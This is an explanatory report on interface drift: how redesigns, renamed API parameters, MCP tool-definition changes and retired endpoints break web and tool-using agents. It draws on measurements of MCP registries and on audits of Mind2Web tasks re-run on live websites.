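# Interface drift: how changes to live websites and APIs break web and tool-using agents

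## What agents rely on in a web page or an API, and how changes break it

Interface drift is change over time in the web pages, API endpoints or tool definitions that an AI agent uses. Companies redesign their websites, retire old ways of calling their software and rewrite the tool descriptions given to models, often with no notice that an agent could receive. When a search box moves, a person quickly finds it and carries on, but an agent may stop, click the wrong thing, or finish the job with a wrong result and no error message.

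A web agent is a language model connected to a browser. It gets a goal in ordinary words, such as finding the price of a kettle, and pursues it on websites built for people. A tool-using agent calls software directly through an application programming interface (API), which is a set of addresses called endpoints, each accepting one kind of request. The two categories overlap. For example, *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes Microsoft's Playwright MCP, which offers a browser to a model as a set of tools.

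Web agents and tool-using agents run the same loop. A program gives the model an observation of the current state, the model writes a response containing an action, and the program carries out the action. The outcome becomes the next observation. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) formalizes this loop for web agents. At step t, the model produces a response yₜ from the history hₜ, which consists of all observations up to t and all the model's earlier responses. Because pages are long, in practice the history keeps only the latest observation and the earlier responses. The program then extracts a browser action from yₜ, such as clicking an element, going to an address, switching tabs or sending the user a message.

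An agent sees a page only through its observation, so a change that doesn't alter the observation does no harm at that step, even if it is obvious to a person. Unlike a fixed script, an agent may also recover from a change, because the loop lets it look at an unexpected page and try something else.

### What a web agent reads

The most direct way for an agent to observe a page is to read its HTML, the code from which the browser draws it. The HTML is complete but very long. Vardanyan, whose company ran a browser agent on real work for a year, describes a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that took more than 100 lines of nested HTML. New colours barely affect what the agent reads, but new wrappers and scripts make the HTML longer and push the useful lines deeper into it.

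An accessibility tree is a text outline of a page's controls and labels, made for screen readers. In it, the same weight field takes up only two entries, a heading and a text box, each with a reference number, so the agent can ask to type into element 39. The agent relies on the label. If a redesign replaces the word on a button with an icon and the developers forget to label the icon, the button loses its name in the tree, even though it still looks clear on screen. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons even in well-known form builders.

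Code changes affect an agent that works from screenshots only if they alter the picture, but the agent has to recognise and locate each control visually. Small targets are hard to hit, and Vardanyan reports repeated misses on calendar widgets whose day cells measure 24 pixels. A set-of-marks makes this easier by drawing numbered labels on the clickable elements, so that the model can answer "click 5". The program has to find those elements in the page's code before it can label them, so a set-of-marks depends on both the code and the appearance. On crowded pages the labels overlap and become unreadable. Ishmam and Marino found that agents were mostly more consistent across versions of a site when they read text than when they read marked screenshots.

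Scripts and some agents also use selectors, which are expressions that find an element by its position or attributes in the page's code. The agent in *WebLists* (Bohra, Saroyan and colleagues, 2025) works through a site once, records its actions as selectors and then replays them as a program. The paper's example is a button that loads more posts on a blog. The selector `.load-more` finds the button by its class, a name that developers attach to elements mainly for styling, while `#blog > a:last-child` finds it as the last link in the blog section. Renaming the class breaks the first selector, and adding a link after the button breaks the second.

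A selector comes from an earlier visit, whereas the observations above are always current, even when they are hard to read. Much of the damage from interface drift occurs because something the agent or its makers kept is out of date, such as a saved selector, a stored tool definition or habits learned in training on an older version of the site.

### What a tool-using agent reads

A tool definition is the name, description and parameter schema that tell a model how to call a tool. The schema is the formal list of parameters with their types. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which AI applications discover and call external tools. In MCP, the application sends a `tools/list` request and gets back the definitions, the model picks a tool, and the application sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

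A server's list of tools may change over time. The server can announce a change, and since the July 2026 version of the standard, each list also carries a freshness time (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the specification's example, that time is 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. An application that keeps the list for a week may present the model with parameters that no longer exist.

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) represents a tool's interface as I = (d, s, C), where d is the description, s is the schema, and C is the set of candidate tools shown to the model. Each can drift independently. A description can keep an example with an old field name, a schema can rename a parameter, and a server can add tools whose descriptions overlap with an existing one. Added tools would hardly affect an ordinary program, which calls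 the function named in its code. But a model chooses from the list each time, so it may choose the wrong tool even if the right one has not changed.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked their drift types against 11 real changelog items from Notion and Stripe. Six matched their description or schema edits, three resembled added or merged neighbouring tools, and two were larger restructurings. These items show that such changes happen, but they are too few to show much about how common each one is.

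A tool-using agent also relies on the version of the software that will carry out its call, but it cannot tell which version that is. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that the call contains a name and arguments but nothing that identifies the version.

### Four things that can happen to the agent

For an agent, how a change affects its next action matters more than whether developers describe the change as a redesign, a new release or a deprecation.

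**The element or endpoint is gone.** The site has dropped the feature, or the company has shut the endpoint. This failure is usually easy to detect, since a selector matches nothing and a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server answers a call to a removed tool with "Unknown tool". But the model may not learn of it, because MCP classes an unknown tool as a protocol error, which applications don't have to pass on to the model. MCP's *Errors*, the documentation for the standard's TypeScript toolkit, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". An accepted MCP proposal, however, made a badly formed argument a tool execution error, which goes to the model so that it can correct the call.

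**The function has moved or been renamed.** The old way of reaching it no longer works. An agent can often find it again by reading the current page or definition, but not by using saved selectors or stored definitions.

**The order of steps has changed.** A shop might start asking for a postcode before it shows prices. Every control the agent knew is still there, but the old sequence no longer works. An API can also add a step. The MCP specification advises servers that keep a shopping basket to return a basket number from one tool and require it in the next, so a server that adopts this advice turns a single call into two.

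**The call succeeds with a different meaning.** Kim and Kang found a case of this silent change in GitHub's own MCP server, where a model can create a code repository by giving only a name. Leaving out the `private` field creates a private repository in version 1.4.0 but a public one in version 1.3.0, which they confirmed by running both releases against a recorder standing in for GitHub's service. A model could therefore read the definition from 1.4.0 and omit the field to create a private repository, only for a rollback or reconnection to send the call to 1.3.0. The call would still be valid, but the repository would be public. A simple precaution is to write `private: true` explicitly, which kept the repository private under both versions.

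Comparing the two definitions would have exposed that difference, but it would not have helped with DBHub, a database server that Kim and Kang also tested. Versions 0.22.2 and 0.22.6 show the model the same relevant definition, but in read-only mode 0.22.2 makes database changes that 0.22.6 rejects.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues restrict "interface drift" to changes that leave a tool's function unchanged, which would exclude the GitHub case. A wider definition that includes changes in function is more useful, because changes that raise no error are probably the hardest for an agent to notice. In an experiment summarized in *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), Kraishan injected faults into tools and found that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

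### Content drift, outages and other look-alikes

Content drift is change in the information a site or API returns while its controls stay the same. For example, Bohra and colleagues use job listings in their benchmark. Companies add and remove postings all the time, so the right answer to "which jobs are open?" changes from week to week, although the clicks that lead to it do not. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, attributing the expiry of tasks on live websites to content drift in general. The distinction matters because content drift requires a new reference answer, while interface drift requires a new path.

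A temporary outage passes without anyone changing the agent. An API's response code gives a first hint of whether a failure is an outage. Stripe, the payments company, uses codes from 400 to 499 for requests that failed because of the information supplied, and codes from 500 upward for faults on its own servers. Stripe's *Error handling* advises correcting a request with invalid parameters before trying again. After a failed connection, it advises sending the same request with the same idempotency key, a token that lets the server recognise a repeat.

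Websites give fewer clues about what has changed. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists A/B tests (in which a company shows different visitors different versions of a page), translation, layouts that adapt to the screen, pop-ups and slow networks among the things that break brittle selectors. One failed run is not enough to distinguish an A/B test from a permanent redesign, but repeating the run over several days, from the same place and account, usually is. Login walls and CAPTCHAs are a separate obstacle, since they can stop an agent even when the site has not changed.

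Sometimes the agent changes while the website or API stays the same. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) counts model upgrades among the sources of drift, because a new model may format its output differently and crash the program that parses it. Anyone who re-runs an old test with a new model has changed two things at once and cannot tell from the score alone which one mattered.

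### Snapshots, sandbox replicas and live benchmarks

Researchers test web agents in three settings, and what a result says about drift depends on what the setting holds fixed.

A snapshot is a saved copy of web pages. Mind2Web, a set of 2,350 tasks from 137 websites, uses snapshots. People carried out each task once, and the test was built from the saved pages and the recorded sequence of actions, called the reference trajectory. At each step, the model receives the saved page and has to predict the next action. The page, its data and the path are fixed, so the test gives the same result years later. But the copy usually supports only the recorded path. If the agent chooses another link that would also have worked, there may be no saved page behind it, and the scoring counts the choice as an error.

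A sandbox replica is a working copy of a website that researchers host themselves, keeping its software and data fixed. WebArena offers four such sites with 812 tasks. The agent can choose its own route, make mistakes and turn back, and a program checks the outcome. Yuan and colleagues object that these replicas lack the pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays of real sites. Because replicas don't change, a good score on one doesn't show whether the agent would still work after a redesign, unless the researchers redesign the replica on purpose. Ishmam and Marino did this by putting six different front ends on the same tasks and data, so that any difference in success comes from the interface.

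A live benchmark tests agents on the current web or on real services. WebVoyager, for example, uses 15 live websites. Only the wording of the task and perhaps a reference answer stay fixed, so live tasks expire as everything else changes. Bohra and colleagues keep the scoring current with a script written for the site, which extracts its data shortly before each test. The agent's output has to match that data. They say that such metrics do not deteriorate over time. That seems right for content drift but too strong for interface drift, since a redesign can break the scoring script as easily as any other script.

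### A search button becomes an icon

In an invented example, an agent has to find the price of a particular kettle in an online shop. The shop's header has a text box with a "Search" button beside it. After a redesign, the header shows only a button with three horizontal bars. Clicking it opens a menu panel containing a magnifying glass, and clicking the magnifying glass opens the text box.

A fixed script fails first. Suppose it finds the text box by an identifier and the button as the second button in the header. If the text box has a new identifier, the script finds nothing and stops with an error, which is the least harmful outcome. If the identifier is unchanged, the box is still in the code but hidden in a closed panel, and most automation tools will wait for it to become visible and then time out. A script that doesn't check visibility fills in the hidden box anyway and clicks whatever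 is now the second button in the header. If that is the basket button, the script may then read a price from the wrong page.

The agent with the accessibility tree used to receive a text box named "Search products" and a button named "Search". Now it gets a button named "Menu", and the word "search" appears nowhere in the tree, because closed panels are normally left out. The agent has to infer that search might be in the menu. If it opens the menu and the search icon has a label, which a sighted visitor wouldn't notice, the tree contains a button named "Search", and the redesign has added two steps. If the icon has no label, the tree contains a nameless button, perhaps among several, and the agent has to try them. An agent reading raw HTML might do better here, since the icon's class could well be something like `icon-search`.

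The agent with the screenshot has also lost the word "Search" and has to know what three bars mean. Once the panel is open, the missing label does not matter, because the screenshot shows a magnifying glass, a common sign for search. The agent still has trouble clicking such a small icon. Numbered marks would help, provided the marking program recognises the icon as clickable. Each type of observation fails in a different place, which is a good argument for Vardanyan's design of reading the accessibility tree and adding screenshots selectively.

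Suppose a benchmark recorded this task before the redesign. The task is now stale, meaning that its wording, reference trajectory or reference answer no longer fits the current site. Here only the trajectory is out of date. Anyone can still find the kettle, so if an agent gets stuck at the menu, the agent is at fault. If an agent opens the menu and finds the price, a grader that compares its clicks with the old recording will mark the success as a failure. A stale task is unsolvable if nobody can now complete it as written, for example because the shop has stopped selling kettles, and a score of zero on such a task doesn't measure the agent's ability.

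### A parameter gets a new name

Platforms such as marketplaces can tell Stripe how many days to hold the money from a sale before it becomes available. Until July 2025, they did this in the Balance Settings API with a parameter called `delay_days`. Stripe then renamed it `delay_days_override`, which makes it clearer that the platform is overriding a default that Stripe would otherwise compute (Stripe changelog, *Renames the parameter for custom settlement timing on the Balance Settings API*, 2025).

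More followed. A month later, with Stripe's *Nests the Balance Settings request object under a new Payments parameter* (2025), the company moved all these settings inside a new, required parameter. In September it made that parameter optional, in Stripe's *Updating Balance Settings no longer requires specifying payment settings* (2025). An agent that wanted a seven-day delay had to send the number differently after the July change and again after the August one, while the September change left it where it was:

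| API version | Where the number of days goes |
|---|---|
| Before 2025-07-30.preview | `settlement_timing` → `delay_days` |
| 2025-07-30.preview | `settlement_timing` → `delay_days_override` |
| 2025-08-27.preview | `payments` → `settlement_timing` → `delay_days_override` |
| 2025-09-30.preview | The same place, but a request may now omit `payments` |

These preview versions affected only platforms that had joined a public preview, and even there nothing breaks at first because Stripe keeps old calls working. According to Stripe's *Versioning*, a request uses the account's default API version unless the caller overrides it, and recent releases of Stripe's code libraries are pinned to the API version that was current when they came out. The old call fails only when someone upgrades, possibly long after July and for an unrelated reason.

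After the upgrade, the old call returns an error. For an unexpected parameter, Stripe's *Error codes* lists `parameter_unknown` and advises, "Remove these and try again." That is sensible for a misspelled extra parameter but not for a renamed one that is still needed. An agent that takes the advice literally deletes `delay_days` and sends the rest, and the second call can succeed. Stripe applies its default timing when a platform has not requested an override, so on a new account the seller's money arrives on the default schedule. The agent should instead look up the parameter's new name and send the seven-day value again. A similar problem occurred in ordinary software when mammadz, a user on a WordPress support forum, found in a Stripe log that the service had rejected a parameter called `level3` and then accepted the same payment without it. The user asked what functionality had been lost.

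The September change makes this mistake easier. Under the August version, an agent that removed every old parameter would have omitted the required `payments` field and, according to Stripe's documentation, received a second error. Since September, the empty request has been valid.

The old call can also fail without an error. Suppose the agent reaches Stripe through an MCP server whose developer has updated everything correctly, including the tool definition, where `delay_days_override` is an optional parameter. The agent's application still holds last week's definition, so the model sends `delay_days: 7`. In August 2025 a developer, abloomston (2025), pointed out that MCP's TypeScript toolkit silently ignored unknown parameters, so tools ran with missing data, and proposed a strict setting, off by default, that would reject them. On a server with the old behaviour, the toolkit drops `delay_days`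 before the tool's code runs. That code sends Stripe a valid request with no delay, Stripe accepts it, and the model gets a success message.

The call can succeed with the old parameter name only if the new parameter is optional and the server ignores unknown parameters. If the server had required the new parameter or rejected the old one, the call would have failed and given the model an error to work from. Without either check, the way to find the mistake is to read the balance settings back after the call and see whether the delay is seven days.

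## How often websites, APIs and tool servers change

Stripe moved one setting twice within a month, although only in a preview version of its API. Measurements across thousands of tool servers suggest that most interfaces rarely change that fast, but a minority often do. The figures are easy to misread because researchers differ in whether they count servers, tools or releases, and in whether they treat a reworded description as a change. The periods they measured also range from three days to five years.

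### Tool definitions

The most direct way to measure change in MCP servers is to install their old releases and compare the tools each one offers. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCPEvol-Bench* for servers published on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. They gathered server names from several directories, found 1,461 matching packages and kept the 515 servers they could run. These had 9,273 versions and 6,436 distinct tools in total. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first version and deprecated another 22.1%.

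That leaves 45.4% of the tools unchanged. These figures don't give an annual rate, because the comparison runs from a server's first version to its last, which may be a few weeks for one server and more than a year for another. The paper's introduction overstates the change by calling the remaining 54.6% "deleted or replaced", since most of those tools still exist in an altered form. In the npm packages, the most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and added tools. Servers running on Smithery, a platform that hosts and lists MCP servers, more often changed the parameters of existing tools. Liu and colleagues suspect that developers on Smithery leave the tools themselves alone to avoid interrupting a running service.

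Changing a tool's input schema can make old calls invalid, unlike rewriting its description. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) examined 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed from one sampled release to the next. In 580 of these, just under half, all previously valid calls stayed valid. For example, Desktop Commander, a server that lets a model run commands on a computer, added a `shell` argument to its `execute_command` tool. An agent with the old definition can still call the tool as before.

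Even when an interface change breaks nothing, a model may plan differently after reading the new definitions. Liu and colleagues tested twelve models with simulated updates that were meant to keep the old functions working, and nine scored lower after the updates.

The 1,197 schema changes also came from far fewer decisions. One server for automating mobile phones added two arguments to 37 tools, and each tool counts separately. The official reference servers, which the MCP project publishes as examples, had 87 changed schemas across 337 pairs of releases, or about one for every four updates. The most downloaded third-party servers had 1,110 across 228 pairs, or almost five per update. Ameur and colleagues chose packages for their status or popularity and say that their results do not estimate a rate for all servers. The results do show that heavily used servers can change a great deal.

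As with DBHub, comparing definitions misses changes in behaviour. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 59 tools for eleven weeks, and 7 began to respond differently without a change in version number.

### What servers advertise in the public registry

The official MCP registry is a public list in which anyone can publish a server. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied the whole registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records going back to September 2025. Kraishan compared consecutive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one version, and found that 51.1% of these servers had changed at least one of three fields: the description, the software packages or the addresses of remote endpoints.

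Under this definition, a server with a single version cannot count as changed. The 4,547 servers that did change are half of those with several versions but only 21% of the registry.

Of the multi-version servers, 40.6% had at least one change that Kraishan calls "silent", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or the destination changed. This differs from a silent change in which a call succeeds but has a different effect. Most of Kraishan's silent changes are probably edited descriptions, since 36.4% of the servers rewrote theirs. A description in this registry is a blurb of at most 100 characters, so rewording it may make no difference to any call.

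Other changes matter more to an agent. Of the multi-version servers, 15.7% have withdrawn a package or an endpoint at some point, and 4.2% (370 servers) have moved their remote endpoint to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan assumes most of these moves were routine migrations. But MCP has no message that announces such a move, so an application that looks up a server by name may start sending requests to a new host without warning the user.

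The census does not cover the tools themselves, because the registry's format has no field for tool definitions and none of the 72,606 records contains one. A developer could rename `delay_days` to `delay_days_override` without changing the server's registry entry, while a server counts as changed even if only its description was edited. The 51.1% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of servers that changed their tools.

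In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the same registry through 120 snapshots between 30 April and 28 July 2026, this time counting a change in any field and including servers with only one version. Over that period, 75.2% of the servers never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Of the servers present at the start of a 30-day window, 11.9% changed at least once within it, and 3.3% changed their description.

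It is tempting to work out such a monthly figure from a daily one. On a typical day, about 1.465% of the entries changed. If every entry were equally likely to change each day, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%,

which is three times what Bharti measured. The formula fails because the same servers change again and again: 15,805 changes came from just 4,652 servers. New servers are especially unsettled. In a group that Bharti could follow from arrival, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

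An agent's exposure depends mainly on which servers it uses. An agent that relies on a few stable servers may see no change for months, while another may depend on a server that changes every week. The percentages above don't account for how much each server is used. The median server in Kraishan's census has one star on GitHub and 7,156 have none, so the figures mostly describe hobby projects and experiments that few agents call. It isn't clear whether this makes them too high or too low, because a hobbyist may abandon a server after the first release or rewrite it often, and the popular packages that Ameur and colleagues examined also changed often. A rate weighted by the number of calls would be more useful to someone running an agent.

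### Servers that stop answering

Servers rarely leave the registry. Of the roughly 19,000 that Bharti observed, only 133 were missing at the end. But an entry can easily stay listed after its server has shut down.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,869 remote endpoints from Smithery by searching for terms such as "browser automation", then checked every week whether each one was available. The share available fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The paper's introduction gives the share of unavailable servers as 20.7%, but that number is the fall in percentage points. The share unavailable was 27.3% in the first week and 48.0% at the last check.

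The most common errors were "Bad Request" (18.9%) and "Internal Server Error" (16.7%). Liu and colleagues attribute both to failed deployments after incompatible updates. That is plausible, but the error codes don't prove it. A "Bad Request" comes from a server that is running but rejected the request, so a new login requirement or an outdated request from the monitoring program could also cause it. The decline is also a net figure, since servers that came back offset some of those that failed.

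*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports an even lower figure for Smithery. In a single check, only 56 of 150 endpoints (37.3%) were reachable, compared with 20 of 29 (69.0%) in the official registry. Sohail took a third of the Smithery sample from the most used servers, a third from ranks 201 to 250 and a third from ranks 1,001 to 1,050, so less-used servers make up more of the sample than they would of most users' setups. A single check also can't distinguish a closed service from a brief outage.

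Some MCP servers last only days. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment, scanned the internet for these servers instead of starting from a registry. Of 464 servers confirmed in one scan, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable about three days later, which the paper attributes to temporary deployments on shared hosting platforms. Many of these were presumably tests that their owners never expected anyone else to use, so the figure is weak evidence about the servers that working agents depend on.

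### Web APIs from 2015 to 2020

*Benchmarking Web API Quality* (Bermbach and Wittern, 2020) covers older web APIs over a longer period, but with a very small sample of 15 endpoints. None of them needed a login, and the providers included Google, Apple and the BBC. For three months in 2015, Bermbach and Wittern sent requests to each endpoint every five minutes from seven regions of the world. They repeated the experiment in 2018 and checked the endpoints again in May 2020.

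Two endpoints went offline permanently over three months in 2015. One began returning errors in the 400 range, which indicate a problem with the caller's request. The other returned such errors for 48 hours and then stopped responding. An agent that trusted those codes would have kept trying to fix a request that had nothing wrong with it.

By May 2020, five of the 15 endpoints appeared to be unavailable, though perhaps not all permanently, and two had changed their authentication requirements. Bermbach and Wittern saw no connection between an API's size or popularity and how long it lasted, but such a small sample would have been unlikely to reveal one. Even if the 15 endpoints had been chosen at random, five failures would be consistent with a true share of unavailable endpoints from about 15% to 58%. The measurements are also dated, since they ended before language-model agents came into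 wide use.

Responses from the surviving endpoints also changed. Between 2015 and 2018, one API's responses to the same requests shrank by 46% and another's grew by 255%. Size alone doesn't distinguish interface drift from content drift, because a longer response may contain new fields or just more content.

*Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) reports on interviews with 17 practitioners, all of whom had to deal with breaking changes. They generally introduced such changes only every three to six months, to give API users time to prepare, but made exceptions for bug fixes and migrations.

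### The retirement of OpenAI's Assistants API

The Assistants API let developers store an assistant, with its model, instructions and tools, on OpenAI's servers and run it on saved conversations called threads. OpenAI released a successor, the Responses API, in March 2025. It planned to retire the old API in the first half of 2026, according to a passage quoted in *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*, a discussion on its developer forum. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 26 August 2025 as the date of the formal notice and 26 August 2026 as the shutdown date. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* confirms that the API closed that day.

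Developers had a generous year's notice, but they had to do much more than change an address. Under the old API, a program started a run and then checked repeatedly whether it had finished. Under the new one, it sends input and receives output, and it has to manage the loop of tool calls itself. Programs could create assistants through the old API, but only a person using OpenAI's dashboard could create the reusable prompts that replaced them. Old threads are no longer accessible, so developers need their own copies of any earlier messages they want to keep.

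On 3 June 2026, twelve weeks before the Assistants API closed, OpenAI announced that it would also retire reusable prompts, with a shutdown date of 30 November. In its migration guide, OpenAI still tells developers to turn their assistants into prompts, but also warns them that prompts are being retired. Anyone who switched to prompts on the day the Assistants API closed would have had to migrate again within 96 days.

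OpenAI's notices for other features and endpoints have been shorter:

| Feature or endpoint | Notice | Shutdown date | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants API | 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Realtime API beta | 15 September 2025 | 12 May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Videos API | 24 March 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 6 months |
| Reusable prompts | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 | About 6 months |
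| Audio translations | 26 August 2026 | 26 February 2027 | 6 months |

OpenAI sends these notices by email and publishes them in its documentation. For models, it also provides a `shutdown_date` field that a program can read. An agent that only calls an endpoint would not normally see the email or the documentation.

OpenAI gives this notice to its own customers, who may have customers of their own. OpenWidget, for example, had built an AI assistant on the Assistants API and decided not to support the API's successor. According to OpenWidget's *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026), it planned to switch the integration off on 25 August 2026, a day before OpenAI's deadline. Its users had nothing to configure and would lose both the assistant and access to its chat history, even though OpenAI had moved the function to a new interface.

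### Websites

Change is harder to measure on websites. A shop doesn't publish version numbers for its checkout page, so researchers have to compare saved copies. Many of the differences they find, such as new prices or a seasonal banner, don't affect an agent looking for the search box.

One alternative is to measure a selector's lifetime, the time until it stops finding the right element. The result depends on the selector as well as the site, since an edit that breaks one selector for a button may leave another working. A/B tests also complicate the measurement, because a selector may fail on Monday and work again on Tuesday.

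A scraper, a program that extracts data from web pages, usually needs several selectors and may fail if any one of them does. If a scraper has 20 selectors that fail independently, each with a 99% chance of lasting the month, the chance that all 20 last is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. But a redesign tends to break many selectors at once, so this calculation is wrong in much the same way as the compounded daily rate for the registry. Scrapers probably fail less often than it predicts, but need more repairs each time.

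How long selectors keep working matters a lot for fixed scripts and for agents that replay saved actions. For an agent that reads the current page, it is more informative to check whether anyone can still complete a task from an earlier year.

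## Re-running archived web tasks on today's websites

Mind2Web, released in June 2023, is a good example of what happens to old web tasks because researchers have repeatedly run its tasks on the live web, repairing some and discarding others. Their results are hard to compare, since one group counted tasks that had become impossible, another also counted tasks whose recorded solution was out of date, and a third replaced broken tasks before counting anything.

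### Scoring each step against a saved page

To build the *Mind2Web* dataset, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers proposed tasks for 137 popular websites and then carried them out in a browser that recorded every action. The researchers checked the recordings and kept 2,350 tasks, with an average of 7.3 actions each. Each action consists of an element on the page and an operation (click, type or select an option).

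In the test, the model predicts each action from the saved page and the correct earlier actions, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. A step succeeds only if both the element and the operation match the recording, and a task succeeds only if every step succeeds. On new tasks from familiar websites, the version of Deng and colleagues' agent with the highest step score got 52.0% of steps right, but only 5.2% of whole tasks.

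This scoring marks an agent wrong for taking a different route. Suppose the task is to find popular upcoming adventure films, and the worker filtered by genre before sorting by popularity. A model that sorts first gets that step wrong, although both orders produce the same list, and one wrong step fails the whole task. The chance of failing this way rises quickly with the number of steps. An agent that never makes a real mistake but chooses an equally good alternative at one step in ten passes only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of seven-step tasks.

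Deng and colleagues partly solved this problem by accepting equivalent elements on the same page, such as a button and the text inside it. They could not accept other routes because the saved pages do not cover them. They acknowledge that this can count valid solutions as failures, and recommend testing on live websites with human help.

### SeeAct's live test

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested their agent, SeeAct, on 90 Mind2Web tasks on live websites. SeeAct sends a screenshot to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, and the model generates a description of the next action. A second step finds the matching element in the page's code. A person watched each run, stopped actions with real consequences such as placing an order, and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

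SeeAct completed 37.8% of the tasks on live websites, compared with 3.3% on the saved pages. When people located the elements that the model had described, it completed 51.1% on live websites and 13.3% on saved pages. FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model trained on Mind2Web, completed more tasks than the text-only GPT-4 on saved pages (4.4% vs. 1.1%) but fewer on live websites (8.9% vs. 13.3%).

SeeAct scored about ten times higher on live websites than on the saved pages, but the websites had not become ten times easier. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the many valid plans that the recordings leave out. Live agents can also go back after a wrong click, which the saved pages do not allow, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Forgiving one wrong step per task on the saved pages raised SeeAct's score only to 12.2%, so single mistakes do not explain most of the gap.

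Before the live test, Zheng and colleagues moved the dates forward in tasks such as flight searches. If a website change had made a task invalid, they replaced it with another from the same part of the dataset. This was reasonable for testing agents, but it removed the evidence of drift, so the test doesn't show how many tasks had expired.

### Mind2Web-Live and its key nodes

*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) turned part of Mind2Web into a live benchmark called Mind2Web-Live. It scores an agent on key nodes, the steps that every route to the goal must pass through, instead of on the recorded path. For the task of finding top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, the key nodes are reaching the page of upcoming films, filtering by genre and sorting by popularity. An agent may start from the homepage or a search engine and apply the filter and the sorting in either order.

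A program checks each key node by looking at the page's address, at the element the agent used, or at the value in that element. Pan and colleagues prefer the address whenever it reflects the step, because a new layout often leaves addresses alone. Some steps leave no trace in the address. For a task on Steam, a shop for computer games, the agent has to find the game Dota 2 and put all its paid add-ons in the basket. The check requires a click on exactly this element:

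`//*[@id="dlc_purchase_action"]/div[2]/a/span`

If Steam inserted another box before the button, `div[2]` might become `div[3]`, and the check would reject a correct click. So although key nodes remove the dependence on one route, they can still become outdated.

Pan and colleagues first excluded all tasks that mentioned specific dates or times. Five computer science students and several of the researchers then tried to carry out 780 of the remaining tasks on the current websites, with two people reviewing each annotation. They found that 96 tasks (12.3%) no longer applied because the site's content or operation had changed. They dropped another 142 because the wording was ambiguous or the key nodes were hard to define, which are faults in the task or limits of the method rather than evidence of drift. After the researchers reworded the instructions for 51 tasks, the final set had 542 tasks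 with 2,439 key nodes.

Pan and colleagues then monitored the tasks with a program that replayed the recorded actions on the live sites and reported any that no longer worked. A person checked the results. Within three months, seven tasks had expired and the recorded path for eleven others had changed. The team deleted the expired tasks and re-recorded the other eleven, which took about half as much human work per task as the original annotation.

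Most of the recordings that broke in those three months were of tasks that people could still do. A failed replay is therefore weak evidence that a task is impossible, although the numbers here are small.

The best agent, based on GPT-4, reached 48.8% of the key nodes in the test set and completed 23.1% of the tasks. On a sample of 40 tasks, Pan and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with MindAct, the agent that Deng and colleagues had trained on the 2023 pages. MindAct did better on saved pages, getting 44.3% of steps correct to GPT-4's 28.4%, but worse on live sites, where it reached 25.5% of key nodes to GPT-4's 41.1%. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the trained model didn't generalize to the web a year later. Outdated training data may have contributed. But if GPT-4 took different routes from the workers, the new scoring would have helped it more than MindAct, so the reversal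 could have occurred even on unchanged websites.

### The audit of April 2025

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that of 650 tasks chosen at random from the original Mind2Web dataset, 47% were either invalid or had an outdated reference trajectory. The researchers checked these tasks as a first step towards building a harder live benchmark.

Xue and colleagues' audit gives a single percentage for tasks that are invalid or have outdated trajectories. They define an invalid task as one that nobody can carry out any longer because the site's structure has changed, a necessary feature has gone or the task itself is out of date. A task with an outdated trajectory may still be possible, such as finding a kettle on a shop's website after a redesign. Almost any split between the two conditions would fit the percentage, so the audit alone doesn't show how many tasks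 are impossible.

Mind2Web-Live allows two rough estimates of how many of the original Mind2Web tasks had become impossible by April 2025. If 12.3% of tasks expire each year, about 21% would have expired in the 22 months between Mind2Web's release and the audit. The second estimate uses the 18 recordings that broke within three months, seven of which belonged to expired tasks. Applying that proportion to the 47% gives about 18%. Perhaps a fifth of the original tasks were therefore impossible, while another quarter were still possible but had outdated recordings. The true share of impossible tasks was probably higher, because both estimates come from a set of tasks without dates. A request for a flight on a particular day becomes impossible once that day has passed, even if the airline's website hasn't changed.

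When choosing tasks for their new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues removed invalid tasks, tasks whose instructions allow several interpretations, and tasks on websites where strong bot protection, such as a CAPTCHA, stops agents from finishing.

Only the filter for invalid tasks is clearly about change over time. An ambiguous instruction was presumably just as ambiguous in 2023. A CAPTCHA block in 2025 could mean that the site had become stricter or that it treats an agent differently from a person, because Deng and colleagues had picked sites that worked with their recording tool and told workers to clear any CAPTCHAs before recording. Removing these sites makes the benchmark a fairer test of navigation, but its scores are then a poor measure of how often an agent gets blocked in real use.

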